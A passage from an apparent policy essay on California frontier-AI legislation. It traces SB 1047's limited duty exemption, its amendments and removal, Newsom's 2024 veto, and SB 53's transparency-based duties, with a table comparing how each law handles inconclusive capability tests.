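The California Legislature softened the test before dropping it. The April 2024 text, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and let developers choose whether to assess a model for it, which the original bill had required. The June text, *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than to exclude the possibility. It specified that reasonable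 assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

The June text also protected developers who claimed the exemption before training and made an honest mistake. They would still count as complying if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the bill's other requirements. This answered much of the complaint about proving a negative.

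The Chamber of Commerce's claim that the bill would prevent developers from training frontier models does not fit the text. A developer without the exemption could train under the bill's other duties, test the finished model and claim the exemption then. It could also claim the exemption before training if it expected the new model to be weaker than an already exempt model, or than a smaller model that clearly had no hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047* points out that once one company had done the work for a given level of capability, others could train weaker models without repeating it. The Chamber still thought that developers faced an impossible task, and this objection does hold for a company training the most capable model yet, which would have no stronger exempt model for comparison.

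The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024, partly because it found the timing confusing. More basically, the bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so the committee thought it made little sense to excuse some of them completely. The change removed the largest reward for weak testing, but it also removed a reward for good testing, because a developer with excellent evidence that its model was harmless would still have had to follow the bill's basic procedures.

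AGORA's archive of AI laws includes the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which would have required every developer of a covered model to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, they would also have needed an independent audit every year.

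### The veto

The legislature passed the bill without the exemption, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill chose models by their size and cost. Small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even if no one used the system in a high-risk setting.

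The point about small models is a fair criticism of where the bill placed the burden of proof. The bill effectively presumed that any model below the size limit was safe, although such a model might have a dangerous specialised capability. Newsom favoured regulation based on a system's "actual risks", but that would need capability tests too, and regulators would still have to decide what to do when the tests were inconclusive.

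California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the AI bill SB 1047, wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but he insisted that any California law rest on empirical evidence and an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. This puts some of the burden on supporters of regulation, who must show that a rule fits the danger before it takes effect. The bill's other prominent opponents included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

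### What SB 53 requires instead

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

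Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The official summary of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, adds that large developers must carry out the frameworks they write. Violations can lead to civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

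The two bills give different answers to the three questions.

| Law | Who produces the evidence? | How strong must it be? | What happens if it is inconclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced | The developer | Strong enough to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, with a margin | The full set of duties applies, and the developer may not release the model if an unreasonable risk remains |
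| SB 1047 as passed | The developer, with yearly outside audits from 2026 | The developer must take reasonable care in testing | The duties apply whatever the tests show, and the developer may not release the model if there is an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 | The developer | The developer describes its own approach | The developer follows its own framework |

Under SB 53, what happens after an inconclusive test depends largely on each company's own framework. If the framework requires safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a capability, the company has to apply them. If it lets the company release the model after an inconclusive test, SB 53's main duties require the company only to report. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies more detailed instructions about elicitation and margins, but it also leaves the first judgement to them.

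A company may also keep its legal framework separate from its better-known promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory obligations. Anyone who wants to know what Anthropic must do under California law when a test is inconclusive therefore has to read the compliance framework as well as the scaling policy.

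SB 53 could still make weak testing less attractive. When a company publishes its methods, outsiders may find better ones, and a careless assessment may later embarrass the company or count against it in court. Publication can therefore increase the share of the loss that the developer expects to bear. If that share rose from 5% to 20%, under the decision rule the developer would apply the safeguards once the probability passed 5%, instead of 20%. That would still be well above society's threshold of 1%. The reports can increase the developer's expected share only if they describe how hard the testers tried.
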